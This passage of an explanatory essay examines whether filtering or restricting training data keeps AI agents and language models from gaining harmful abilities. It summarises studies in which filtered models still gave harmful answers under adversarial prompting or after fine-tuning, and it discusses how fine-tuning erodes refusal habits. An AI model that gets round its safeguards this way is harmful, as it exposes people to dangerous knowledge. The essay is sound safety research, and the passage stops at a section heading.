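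In large problems, the first obstacle is the number of states. Eight boxes on a five-by-five grid have more than a million arrangements, as Bortkiewicz and colleagues note. A computer can still handle that many. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) describes a harder case from OGBench, in which a robot arm presses buttons and each press also changes the neighbouring buttons. If each button can be on or off, 40 buttons have about a trillion configurations.

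When states are continuous, trajectories may never meet exactly, in which case an audit of the literal records finds no stitching. The auditor therefore has to decide which states to merge. An auditor who merges too few will miss combinations that the agent's network will make, and one who merges too many will report dangers that do not exist.

An auditor can replace the exact calculation with a learned agent that searches for harm, but this gives only a lower limit on the possible harm, which a better algorithm can raise later. Failing to find harm is therefore weak evidence that none is possible. On Baek and colleagues' hardest stitching task, an auditor using the previous best method would have concluded that the goals were almost out of reach, but their own method reached them most of the time with the same kind of data.

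### Who labels the harm?

Every filter and audit needs labels for what is harmful. In the SafetyGymnasium test, the simulator supplied them. With real recordings, people or programs must supply the labels, and they can make mistakes, just as users do when they specify rewards. The proposal might therefore seem only to move the problem of misspecified rewards to an earlier stage.

But a trainer labels harm once, before anyone uses the agent, whereas users may write any number of rewards afterwards. Reviewers can also look at events that have already happened, which is easier than predicting what a policy will do to maximise a reward. When they are unsure, they can delete the record and accept a less useful agent. Someone writing a reward has no equally simple way to be cautious, because a large penalty in the wrong place can itself cause harm, as it did in the corridor.

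Reviewers have to label harmful steps almost perfectly. If a dataset contains 1,000 harmful steps and reviewers catch 99% of them, ten remain, and a reward can make an agent seek out exactly those ten. Repetition helps in a small world where states recur exactly. If the 1,000 steps are 20 state-action pairs recorded 50 times each, recognising one record lets the trainer delete the other 49. This protects against random slips, but reviewers who do not see why an action is harmful will pass all 50 records. With continuous states, every record is slightly different, so a missed one may not match any that reviewers caught.

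Stitched harm is harder still, because there is no record to label. Reviewers would rightly approve both the recording of the knife at the counter and the recording of the walk to the nursery. Someone has to write a rule, such as "no knife in the nursery", that also applies to situations nobody recorded. Writing such a rule resembles writing a reward but is easier, because the rule only has to specify what is forbidden, not how much every other outcome is worth.

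Who writes the rules also matters. A developer usually has to label the data before knowing where the robot will work, and holding a knife is normal in a restaurant kitchen but not in a nursery. The developer also loses sales if cautious labels make the robot less useful, while the people in the nursery bear the risk if the labels are too lax. Outside reviewers could help, because they can read a list of forbidden situations before the robot is sold, though they can't review rewards that its users have not yet written.

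## Can a model learn a harmful ability from data that never show it?

A network that predicts well may be able to predict what an action would do even if that action was deleted from its training data. Nobody appears to have measured this in a zero-shot control agent, and the most direct controlled tests of filtering use models of language, images and proteins. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from a large body of text. Its developer then usually trains it on example conversations, partly so that it refuses harmful requests. The user states a task in a prompt, which takes the place of the test-time reward. Someone with enough access can also fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller dataset of their own.

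These language models have no support constraint. They give every possible next token some probability, so deleting text never makes a sentence impossible. Forbidding continuations that aren't in the data would be impractical, because almost every long sentence is new and the model could do little more than recite its data. The experiments therefore test only the protection that comes from ignorance, by checking whether a model that has never seen something harmful can still produce it. Fine-tuning is a stronger intervention than a reward, because it gives the model new data.

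### A world of invented medicines

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built a synthetic world called MedSafetyWorld to control every fact a model saw. It contains 10,000 invented compounds and 1,500 health outcomes, each labelled safe or unsafe. A program generated 20,000 random links from single compounds to outcomes and 6,000 from pairs of compounds, then wrote each link in 1,400 ways.

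A forward statement names a compound and gives its outcome, as in "drug B leads to heart failure". A reverse statement starts from the outcome and gives a compound that causes it. Only reverse statements about unsafe outcomes count as harmful in this world, because a reader could learn from them how to hurt someone. A forward statement about an unsafe outcome is an ordinary warning about side effects.

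The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens, then taught each one to answer permitted questions and refuse harmful ones. Every model refused harmful questions when asked directly, so the researchers measured how often each gave a correct harmful answer under adversarial prompting, and how often it did so after fine-tuning on harmless examples.

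| Treatment of the pretraining data | Harmful answers under adversarial prompting | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reverse statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful reverse statements rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All statements about unsafe outcomes removed | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Harmful reverse statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The models in the first row had never seen a reverse statement about an unsafe outcome in pretraining. About 13 single compounds cause each outcome, so a random guess would be right about once in 750 tries, too rarely to explain their results. The models could combine two kinds of statement in the remaining data, since the side-effect warnings contained every harmful link in the forward direction and the statements about safe outcomes repeatedly showed how to reverse a forward link. The data also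 included sentences that mention a compound and its outcome without saying which causes which, and these may have made the step easier.

Removing everything about unsafe outcomes stopped this, but it lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73.46% to 53.89%. Li, Tang and colleagues conclude that the model had too little data left to answer safe questions well. But part of the drop was unavoidable, because some permitted questions are about side effects, and a model that has never read about side effects cannot answer them. If the three kinds of permitted question counted equally and the models did equally well on each, getting every question of one kind wrong would lower accuracy to about 49%. The model may therefore have lost little or no accuracy on questions about safe outcomes. The loss on side effects still matters, because people need those warnings.

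### Teaching a model to check its own output

The last row of the table shows the method that Li, Tang and colleagues propose. They split the pretraining text into short segments and insert a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each one. The text ends after the first unsafe segment and its verdict. A model trained on this learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if the verdict is "unsafe". In MedSafetyWorld, it kept 75.0% accuracy on permitted questions.

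The timing of the verdicts matters. When the researchers added them only after pretraining, adversarial prompts still drew out harmful answers 44.2% of the time, a higher rate than with filtering alone.

In a harder version of the world, compounds cause intermediate changes in the body, and pairs of those changes cause outcomes. The data contain a backward statement for every step, including those that lead to unsafe outcomes, and leave out only the complete backward chain. An agent that stitches recorded steps together likewise has data on the individual steps but not the full sequence. In this harder world, the rate was 64.2% with verdicts added only after pretraining and 16.8% with verdicts throughout.

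The method leaves the ability in place, since these models saw the same facts as the filtered ones. It adds a habit of stopping, which training can remove. Li, Tang and colleagues also pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. When the developer controlled how customers fine-tuned and ran the model, the model complied with harmful requests 0% of the time after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without that control, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. Like the penalties on out-of-data actions, the verdicts discourage a behaviour without ruling it out.

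### Facts that stayed missing

Filtering did much better in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to potentially dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a trained classifier to check some documents a second time.

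O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with public exam questions that are harmless but require knowledge of the removed field. A model could score well without that knowledge, because always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second format, where the models rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not appear to decline.

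The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 fine-tuning updates on 300 million tokens of text about the removed field, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, whereas harmless fine-tuning in MedSafetyWorld led to harmful answers 43.2% of the time. This difference makes sense if the MedSafetyWorld models already had the knowledge and were only refusing to use it, while O'Brien and colleagues' models lacked it.

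The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could still use the missing facts when someone supplied them. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions that would be hard without a particular scientific abstract and easy with it, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read and reason about them, which is also why the models kept their general performance. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the network's internal activity on harmful topics stopped the models from using the supplied facts, but no defence the researchers tested worked when testers both supplied the information and fine-tuned the model. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore find the facts it lacks, although, as the researchers point out, a person could use the same search tool without the model.

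Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute what the fine-tuning result proves. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argue that the resistance may not come from the missing information, and that safe data can still support a harmful task.

### Rewriting instead of removing

To avoid losing data, a trainer might rewrite harmful records instead of deleting them. The usual argument is that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to recognise it. In MedSafetyWorld, Li, Tang and colleagues rewrote each harmful statement so that it explicitly called the unsafe outcome dangerous. The resulting models gave more harmful answers than models trained without the statements, likely because a model can still learn a link from a statement that warns about it.

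Tests on real text gave similar results. SafeLM, a public model whose makers filtered and rewrote its pretraining data, complied with harmful requests in 60.9% of adversarial tests, compared with 64.2% for an ordinary model of the same size. The comparison is imperfect because SafeLM trained on about six times as much text.

O'Brien and colleagues tried replacing true information with false information. They had a language model falsify documents from the removed field, once subtly and once drastically, and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. This slowed relearning slightly, but it was not clearly better than deletion and often raised the models' scores on the removed subject. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models biology vocabulary, which helped them exploit clues in the questions. They also suspect that documents falsified one at a time did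 not give the models a consistent false belief.

Rewriting has an extra drawback for control agents because it can misrepresent which actions are safe. Suppose a record shows the robot turning right over the ledge, and a trainer changes the next state so that the turn appears to end at a wall. The right turn stays in the support of the data, so a support-restricted agent may take it. Deleting the record would have ruled out the turn. If the trainer instead changed the action, so that the robot appeared to turn left and fall, the safe left turn would look dangerous.

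### What changes as models grow

In measurements so far, filtering has mostly worked better on larger models, even though they infer more from the same data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. These models learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, much as a language model fills in words. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size.

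In one test, the models ranked changes to a protein by their effect, and the rankings were scored against laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest size, the unfiltered models' score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered models' rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23. Filtering therefore reduced viral ability most in the largest models and barely affected their performance on other proteins. The researchers trained each model only once, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain.

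Language models show a similar trend. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed individual medical tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computation. When they removed whole documents, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 as much. Both effects grew with model size.

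These comparisons are relative, though. The gap widens because the unfiltered models improve faster, but the filtered protein models also improved on viral proteins as they grew. A developer deciding whether a filtered model is too dangerous to release needs to know what it can do, rather than how far it lags behind a hypothetical unfiltered one. By that measure, a large filtered model can be more dangerous than a small one, even if the gap is wider.

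Some of the filtered protein models' ability evidently carries over from permitted data. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model further on measurements from non-viral proteins alone, its viral score rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before further training. After both models had received the same training, the unfiltered model still scored 0.091 higher.

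Fine-tuning on the removed families restored almost all the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing on the largest model. The cost rose with model size. Larger models learned faster per step but had more lost performance to recover. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single fine-tuning run of the kind in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, so even 10,000 steps is a small obstacle for someone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data, more than the computing, to be the bottleneck. Both are reasons to control access to the removed data as well as delete them from the training set.

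### What the remaining data give away

Filtering failed in MedSafetyWorld but largely worked in the biology experiments until someone put the removed data back. This is most likely because the removed content could be inferred from the remaining data in MedSafetyWorld, but mostly could not be in the biology experiments.

About 13 of the 10,000 invented compounds cause any given outcome, so naming one of them takes about log₂(750), or 9.6, bits of information. If the side-effect warnings stay in the data, they supply all of those bits, and the model only has to work back from the outcome to the compound. If the warnings are removed too, no network of any size can recover the links, because the program drew them at random and nothing else in the data contains information about them.

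Real facts lie somewhere between these extremes. Similar compounds tend to have similar effects, so a good enough chemist could predict some removed facts from the remaining ones, and a good enough model might too. The near-zero rates in MedSafetyWorld after complete removal are therefore partly due to its random links. A filter on real data could remove every statement of a fact and still leave enough to infer it.

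When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the protein data, performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that the removed content was mostly specific to each family. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many sequences made the average loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as large. A narrow filter therefore had much of the effect of a broad one, whereas in MedSafetyWorld only the broad filter worked.

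The breadth of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* probably also helped. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) criticises the filter's classifier because, at a setting that catches 98% of the target documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are targets. But the documents removed by mistake are likely to be close to the target subject, and a model could infer what is missing most easily from documents like these. A more precise filter would keep more useful text but might protect less. Nobody seems to have tested this by training otherwise identical models with a precise filter and a broad one, then asking them questions whose answers follow from documents close to the target subject.

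When a filtered model shows a forbidden ability, it is also hard to tell whether the model inferred the ability or learned it from a few passages that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from a corpus that was meant to be English, because scraps of French remained inside English documents. In MedSafetyWorld, the researchers generated all the text themselves, so they could rule out such leakage, which is the experiment's main advantage over tests on real text.

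### Harm made of harmless parts

Images are a difficult case because a harmful picture may consist of ordinary things. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images and had each version produce 10,000 pictures. They chose 90% of the prompts to provoke unsafe images. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the output was unsafe, and when none were, 16.6% of the output still was. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe, whatever the training data.

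Mislabelled training images explain little of this. When the researchers discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. They suggest that the generator can compose unsafe scenes from individually safe images. The share of unsafe training images strongly affected how much nudity and sexual content the model produced, since a model has to see such content before it can draw it. The share had no consistent effect on hate or self-harm, where the meaning depends on context and a humiliating scene, for example, may contain only ordinary people and objects.

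The unsafe output also depended on the separate language network that the generator used to read its prompts, which other developers had trained on other data. Replacing that network with one trained for safety lowered the rate of unsafe output from 16.6% to 9.6%. A trainer who filters one dataset but builds on a component from elsewhere has filtered only part of what the model learns from. Fine-tuning on entirely safe images raised the original 16.6% rate by 8.7 percentage points, while tripling the size of the generator made almost no difference.

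O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning them. A propensity, such as using toxic language or going along with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. They hypothesise that this explains why filtering for toxicity has sometimes made models less robust. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, survey the evidence and similarly find that filtering works best for entire fields of science or engineering, and less well for simple propensities and niche topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes filtering as more effective for broad domains than for narrow behaviours.

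Casper and colleagues still list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge, in realistic settings, from data that a filter has approved. MedSafetyWorld shows that they can in principle, but its models are tiny and its harmful facts are one short step from permitted ones. The largest model in the experiments discussed here has only 6.9 billion parameters, and none of the tests required a filtered model to reason at length towards a missing fact.

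### Deleted actions that the network can infer

Recordings of a robot are more like MedSafetyWorld than a library of biology, because physical movement is highly regular. In the maze from which Jeen and colleagues deleted every left tilt, a left tilt is close to the mirror image of a right tilt, and the data contained plenty of right tilts. Their network did not learn this symmetry and overestimated the value of the deleted actions. A better network, or one with the symmetry built in, could accurately predict the effect of a left tilt without any examples of one. Similarly, a model trained on a vacuum cleaner's right turns in a thousand corridors does not need a record of the right turn at the top of the stairs to predict where the vacuum cleaner would end up.

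Deleting actions from the training data may therefore delay a harmful ability in a control agent for less time than deleting documents delays one in a language model. An assistant can be useful without data on a whole field of biology, but a robot needs data showing right turns and the effects of gravity to be useful.

A batch-constrained robot would still turn left, whatever it had inferred. But the program that recognises recorded actions is usually a trained network, so it can generalise too. If it treats the corridor above the stairs like the thousand others, it will classify the right turn as recorded and let the robot take it.

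## How much usefulness does a restricted dataset cost?

A robot that never turns right in the corridor is safe from the ledge, but it is no help to anyone who needs something on the right. To measure that loss, let J(π) be the expected discounted return of a policy π under a reward r, and let S be the support of the data. The cost of the restriction for that reward is

C(r, S) = the highest J(π) of any policy − the highest J(π) of any support-restricted policy.

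The matching measure of danger is W(S), the highest chance of harm under any support-restricted policy. An auditor computes it by rewarding harm.

Suppose the trainer adds recordings, so that S grows. Every policy that stayed within the old support also stays within the new one, so the set of support-restricted policies keeps all its members and may gain some. The second term of the cost is a maximum over this set, so it rises or stays the same, while the first term does not depend on the data. Adding support therefore never raises the cost and, by the same reasoning, never lowers the worst-case harm.

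But a new recording may make the robot more useful without making it more dangerous, or more dangerous without making it more useful. The restriction also makes the robot much less useful to a user who wants it to go over the ledge, as intended. A trainer should therefore measure the loss of usefulness only over rewards that honest users are likely to set, weighted by how common those rewards are. W has no such weights, because a single malicious user is enough to cause harm.

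### A store room beside the ledge

Suppose the right turn in the corridor now leads onto a landing at the top of the ledge. From there, the robot can drive into a store room, which it cannot leave, or over the edge, which ends the run. It gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the store room, and it can collect the first of these on its third step at the earliest. With γ = 0.9, its best return is therefore 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1.

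The route to the store room and the route over the edge both include the right turn. This does not matter if the landing is dry, because the trainer can keep the right turn and delete only the drive over the edge. But if the landing is slippery and one right turn in ten ends in a fall, keeping the route to the store room also keeps some risk of falling, and the best return any policy can get is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

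| Recorded behaviour | Cost, dry | Highest chance of a fall, dry | Cost, slippery | Highest chance of a fall, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turns only | 8.1 | 0 | 7.29 | 0 |
| Also right turns into the store room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Also driving over the edge | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

These losses in usefulness are for the store-room reward. A user who wants the robot at the goal on the left loses nothing in any row. If one user in twenty needs the store room, deleting right turns on the slippery landing reduces usefulness by an average of only 0.36 per user, but the user who needs the store room loses all of it. The broad filter in MedSafetyWorld had a similarly uneven effect, since much of the lost accuracy probably came from questions about side effects.

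The trainer can also collect new data. Suppose the robot can creep onto the landing, which takes three extra steps but never causes a slip. Creeping gives a return of 8.1 × 0.9³ = 5.9. If the trainer records creeping and deletes the fast turn, the loss in return falls from 7.29 to about 1.4 and the chance of a fall stays at 0.

Experiments measure C only indirectly, through how far a trained agent falls short of a reference agent. Even with a perfect reference, that shortfall equals C plus whatever the agent loses by learning imperfectly.

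### A humanoid trained on 29 hours of human motion

The most detailed measurements of what a zero-shot agent can do after training on a particular set of recordings come from Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained it on 8,902 motion-capture recordings of people, about 29 hours in total, including walking, dancing, throwing and everyday activities at home. They left out motions that involve objects, such as stepping onto a box.

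The recordings show how a body moved but not which commands would make the simulated body move that way, so the agent also had to practise in a simulator. It took 30 million steps there, or about 278 hours at 30 steps per second, which is nearly ten times the length of the recordings.

The training method, FB-CPR, adds a pull towards the recordings to the FB method. It first turns short stretches of recorded motion into task vectors by averaging B over their states. Another network, the discriminator, then receives a body state together with a task vector and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the recordings rather than from the agent's practice. For a perfect discriminator,

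log(D / (1 − D)) = log(frequency in the recordings / frequency in the agent's practice).

FB-CPR uses this number as an extra reward. It is positive for states that the agent visits too rarely compared with the recordings and negative for states that it visits too often. A value network Q learns to predict the discounted sum of this extra reward, and the policy maximises

F(s, a, z)ᵀz + α × Q(s, a, z), with α = 0.01.

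The task vectors the agent practised came 60% from recorded motions, 20% from states it had reached during practice and 20% from random draws.

Tirinzoni and colleagues then tested the finished agent on 45 rewards, including ones for moving at a certain speed or raising one hand. For comparison, they trained TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, from scratch on each reward and kept the best of five runs. Meta Motivo averaged 61% of TD3's return. A larger version, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, averaged 72%.

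The smaller model's results varied widely between kinds of reward. The last column below shows scores for a planner that repeatedly tries 256 candidate plans in the true simulator. The planner uses no recordings, so its scores roughly indicate how hard each task is. All scores are shares of TD3's return.

| Kind of reward | Number of rewards | Meta Motivo | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
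| Locomotion | 8 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Sitting, lying and splits | 6 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Locomotion in a low posture | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Crawling | 8 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Rotating | 6 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Jumping | 1 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Handstand | 1 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

A low score in the Meta Motivo column may reflect how rarely a skill appears in the recordings, how hard the task is, or both. People stand and walk far more often than they do handstands, and Tirinzoni and colleagues say that the agent struggles with tasks far from the recorded motions, such as movements on the ground. But the planner also failed at the handstand, so that task may just be hard. The recordings also include crawling, jumping, headstands and cartwheels, so a low score does not mean that the data had nothing similar.

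Rotation is better evidence that the data matter. On the two rewards for spinning around one particular axis, Meta Motivo reached 3% and 1% of TD3's return, while the planner reached 73% and 80%. Crawling scores also varied more than their average suggests. On two crawling rewards that differ only in the required speed, Meta Motivo reached 90% of TD3's return when it had to stay in place and 8% when it had to move.

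### Why the missing 39% is not the cost

Meta Motivo is not support-restricted, so its shortfall does not measure C. It penalizes states that the recordings never reach but does not prohibit them. An exact log-ratio would prohibit them, because it would be minus infinity there. The method instead uses a trained discriminator, which gives finite values, and multiplies their predicted sum by 0.01. The penalty applies to states rather than actions because the recordings contain no actions.

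The agent went beyond its recordings. Tirinzoni and colleagues ran it with 10,000 random task vectors and compared each run with the closest recorded motion, and most runs did not closely match any recording. The TD3 returns used for comparison are also below the best possible, since the planner slightly outscored TD3 on locomotion.

The formula for C also leaves out a benefit of the recordings. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained plain FB in the same simulator without them, it scored 10% of TD3's return. It learned roughly how to stand up but could not stay standing. A method for discovering varied skills did even worse, because it learned to lie still on the floor in many positions, which counted as variety. With 69 numbers to choose at every step, an unguided learner finds few useful movements. Pulling the agent towards human motion made it about six times as useful, even though a restriction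 cannot help an agent that already finds the best policy.

Practice in the simulator mattered too. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained an offline agent on all 30 million practice transitions, using Cetin and colleagues' advantage weighting, and it did substantially worse than the agent that had practised for itself. In two mazes with a four-legged robot, the offline agent reached 67% of its goals in the first and 28% in the second. FB-CPR, which used the same recordings and also practised, reached 90% and 53%.

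This complicates the proposal, because the support argument works best for a fixed log that the trainer can inspect. An agent that practises produces most of its own data. Even if the trainer deletes falls from the 29 hours of recordings, the agent can still fall during its 278 hours of practice, so the trainer would also have to filter the practice data or keep the agent from falling.

### What the data add to a vague reward

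An agent can earn a lower return and still be as useful. Tirinzoni and colleagues asked 50 people to compare clips of Meta Motivo and TD3 on the same tasks. On the reward tasks, people judged the two agents about equally successful, although TD3 had earned much more reward. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. On tasks where the goal was to reach a particular pose, the figures were 69% and 6%.

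So part of the missing 39% of return might not matter to a user. A reward for moving forward, for example, usually has no term for how the arms should move, and an agent that flails them can score just as well or better. However, the evaluators judged success and naturalness, not safety, and a natural movement can still be dangerous.

Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested some deliberately vague rewards. One of them described running with a single condition:

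reward = 1 if vₓ² + v_y² > 2, otherwise 0,

where vₓ and v_y are the horizontal speeds of the hips. This does not mention a direction, a posture or even the use of legs. TD3 found completely unnatural ways to satisfy it. Meta Motivo ran forwards, probably because most people in the recordings who run also run forwards.

Two other rewards were for standing still with the right ankle above a height of 0.5 or 1.2. Lifting the ankle above 1.2 would have satisfied both, but Meta Motivo raised it only as far as each reward required. When the team combined walking with raising the arms, Meta Motivo reached 74% of TD3's return, and about 98% of the evaluators found its movement more natural than TD3's.

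The recordings therefore supply defaults for whatever the user did not think to specify. These defaults protect against careless rewards by influencing which permitted behaviour the agent chooses, whereas the support argument covers only which behaviours are possible. They protect only weakly against a reward that clearly favours something harmful, because such a reward can still override them.

The defaults also depend on who was recorded. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that policies learned by imitation often inherit their demonstrators' biases and limitations. A user who wants the robot to run backwards has to say so, and the defaults may suit a user with an unusual gait or home less well than they suit other people.

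### A real robot needs more than human recordings

Li and colleagues used a version of FB-CPR to train BFM-Zero, an agent for a real humanoid robot. BFM-Zero learned from 40 recordings, about 2.4 hours in total, and from practice in simulation. On the robot, it can walk, crouch, sit and raise its arms in response to rewards, and combine some of these actions.

The robot needed more than recordings of human motion to operate safely. Li and colleagues added penalties for driving joints to their limits, changing commands abruptly, letting body parts touch, and tilting or sliding the feet. A separate value network predicts these penalties, and the policy balances them against doing the task and moving like a human. Without the penalties, scores in simulation barely changed and sometimes improved, but the real robot became highly unstable. It used large commands that the simulator models poorly,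 and it placed its feet less precisely than in simulation.

A trainer looking only at simulated scores might have removed the penalties, thinking they restricted the agent needlessly. Recordings of human poses could not replace the penalties, because they contain no motor commands. If the harm comes from the commands, removing dangerous poses from the data would not prevent it.

Deleting too much can also make a robot less safe. BFM-Zero began about 30% of its practice runs in randomly generated falling positions, and the real robot can get up after someone pulls it to the ground. Deleting every record of a robot on the floor would also delete the records of it getting up. A robot can fall because someone pushes it, so the data should leave out the actions that cause falls but keep the recoveries.

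### Methods that lose less on narrow data

Narrow data makes an agent less useful partly because of the learning method, and a better method can reduce that loss without new recordings. Value penalties reduced it for FB on small datasets. Jajoo and colleagues got a similar benefit from regularised latent dynamics prediction (RLDP), which learns features without relying on predictions of what a policy will do next.

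One experiment compared RLDP with FB and other zero-shot methods on six narrow D4RL datasets, the medium and medium-expert ones for each of the three robots. Every method's policy training included the same added term, which pulls the policy towards recorded actions. Over ten training runs per dataset, RLDP beat all the other methods on five of the six datasets. In a further test, using predictions of the policy's own future to learn the features lowered performance.

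On broad exploratory data, the results were mixed. RLDP averaged 733 to FB's 567 on a jumping task for a four-legged robot, but only 493 to FB's 977 on a flipping task for a two-legged walker. RLDP's advantage is therefore mainly on the kind of narrow data a cautious trainer would end up with.

Jajoo and colleagues also proved a limit on the return that RLDP can lose when it predicts one step ahead:

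loss of return ≤ D × R / (1 − γ)² × √(L / (1 − √(L/λ))) + ε / (1 − γ)

L is the training loss, λ is the weight of the term that keeps features apart, and R is the largest possible reward. ε measures how far the policy falls short of choosing its highest-valued action. D measures the mismatch between the occupancies of the best policy and the learned one, relative to the data. The result also assumes that the reward and the learned values are weighted sums of the features.

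Better training shrinks the bound by reducing L and ε. But the theorem requires D to be finite, and a support-restricted agent cannot meet that condition if the best policy relies on an action absent from the data. In the store-room example, better learning cannot help a support-restricted robot whose data contain only left turns. Today's scores on narrow data therefore overstate how much usefulness curation permanently removes, because the part of the loss due to imperfect learning should shrink as methods improve, while C stays the same.

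### The case for diverse data

A developer who does not know what users will ask for has a reason to collect as many kinds of behaviour as possible. Researchers who build humanoid controllers generally take this view. Yuan and colleagues describe large and varied behaviour data as the basis for a general controller that can adapt to many tasks without extensive retraining.

In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 102 million frames of human motion. That is about 567 hours at 50 frames per second, roughly 20 times as much as Meta Motivo had. In their method, the amount of data comes mainly from practice in simulation, and the recordings determine how varied that practice is. Adding recordings therefore helps only if they add new kinds of movement.

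Zeng and colleagues' controller reduced the average position error by over 10% compared with existing controllers when following poses relative to the robot's own position, and by 82% when the robot also had to be in the right place. They also changed the network and the training objective, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the data. Their robot also follows a reference motion instead of maximising a reward. A controller that copies whatever motion it receives has much to gain from varied data, but we can't infer from this how much an agent that chooses its own motions would gain.

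Tirinzoni and colleagues provide some evidence for such an agent. They trained Meta Motivo at three network sizes on between 6.25% and 100% of its recordings, and larger networks made better use of larger datasets. But this test, too, measured how well the agent tracked motions.

### The case against it

Widening the dataset's support can raise the worst-case harm but never lower it. Because an agent can stitch together parts of different recorded routes, the number of possible routes grows faster than the data. In the hall where 100 recorded routes meet, adding one more creates 201 new ways through, and a reviewer has seen only one of them. More varied data also made the hopper more sensitive to wrong rewards.

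Reviewing also takes longer. A person working eight hours a day could watch Meta Motivo's recordings in under four days, but would need 71 days to watch Zeng and colleagues' recordings. A company could afford that, but a tired reviewer will miss more.

The extra data may not help. When Li and colleagues trained BFM-Zero on 6.5 hours of recordings from another collection instead of its usual 2.4 hours, its scores on rewards fell. They suspect the smaller collection was closer to the tasks they tested. They trained each version only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

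Tirinzoni and colleagues ran a more careful comparison with a simulated two-legged walker. They had 5 million transitions from undirected exploration and 1.3 million from demonstrations by agents trained for particular tasks. Over ten training runs, they tested each learner on 42 rewards that the demonstrations did not include and measured its return as a share of an expert's.

| Learner | Exploration only | Demonstrations only | Both |
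|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FB | 0.52 | not reported | 0.60 |
| FB with advantage weighting | not reported | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Adding demonstrations to the exploration data helped plain FB, but the weighted learner got worse when exploration data were added to its demonstrations. The best policy within the support of the combined data must be at least as good as the best one within the support of the demonstrations alone, so the learner evidently failed to find it. A learner that closely imitates its data does better when most of the data are worth imitating.

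The weighted learner did about as well with 1.3 million demonstrated transitions as plain FB did with 5 million exploratory ones. On these tasks, a trainer could have left out the exploration data with little loss of performance. That matters for safety because undirected exploration records whatever the robot happens to do, including falls and collisions, while people choose what to demonstrate. The result may not carry over to tasks very different from the demonstrated ones, since the test rewards belonged to the same three families (running, spinning and crawling).

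Variety is therefore worth collecting when it adds tasks that people want, and undirected exploration is a risky way to get it. A developer with many kinds of customers could also train several narrow agents instead of one broad one. Splitting the 100 routes through the hall among ten agents, with ten routes each, would reduce the total number of possible ways through from 10,000 to 1,000. This works only if users cannot switch agents mid-task. Otherwise, a user could have the kitchen agent pick up a knife and then start the nursery agent, whose training data may not include a robot holding one.

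## Does the limit survive further learning or a changed environment?

The support argument applies to an agent that stops learning when pretraining ends and works in the world its data came from. Owners have good reasons to let an agent keep learning and to use it in other environments. A robot that cleans a new flat badly could improve with practice, and the flat's floor may be more slippery than any in the recordings.

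### Searching for a better task vector

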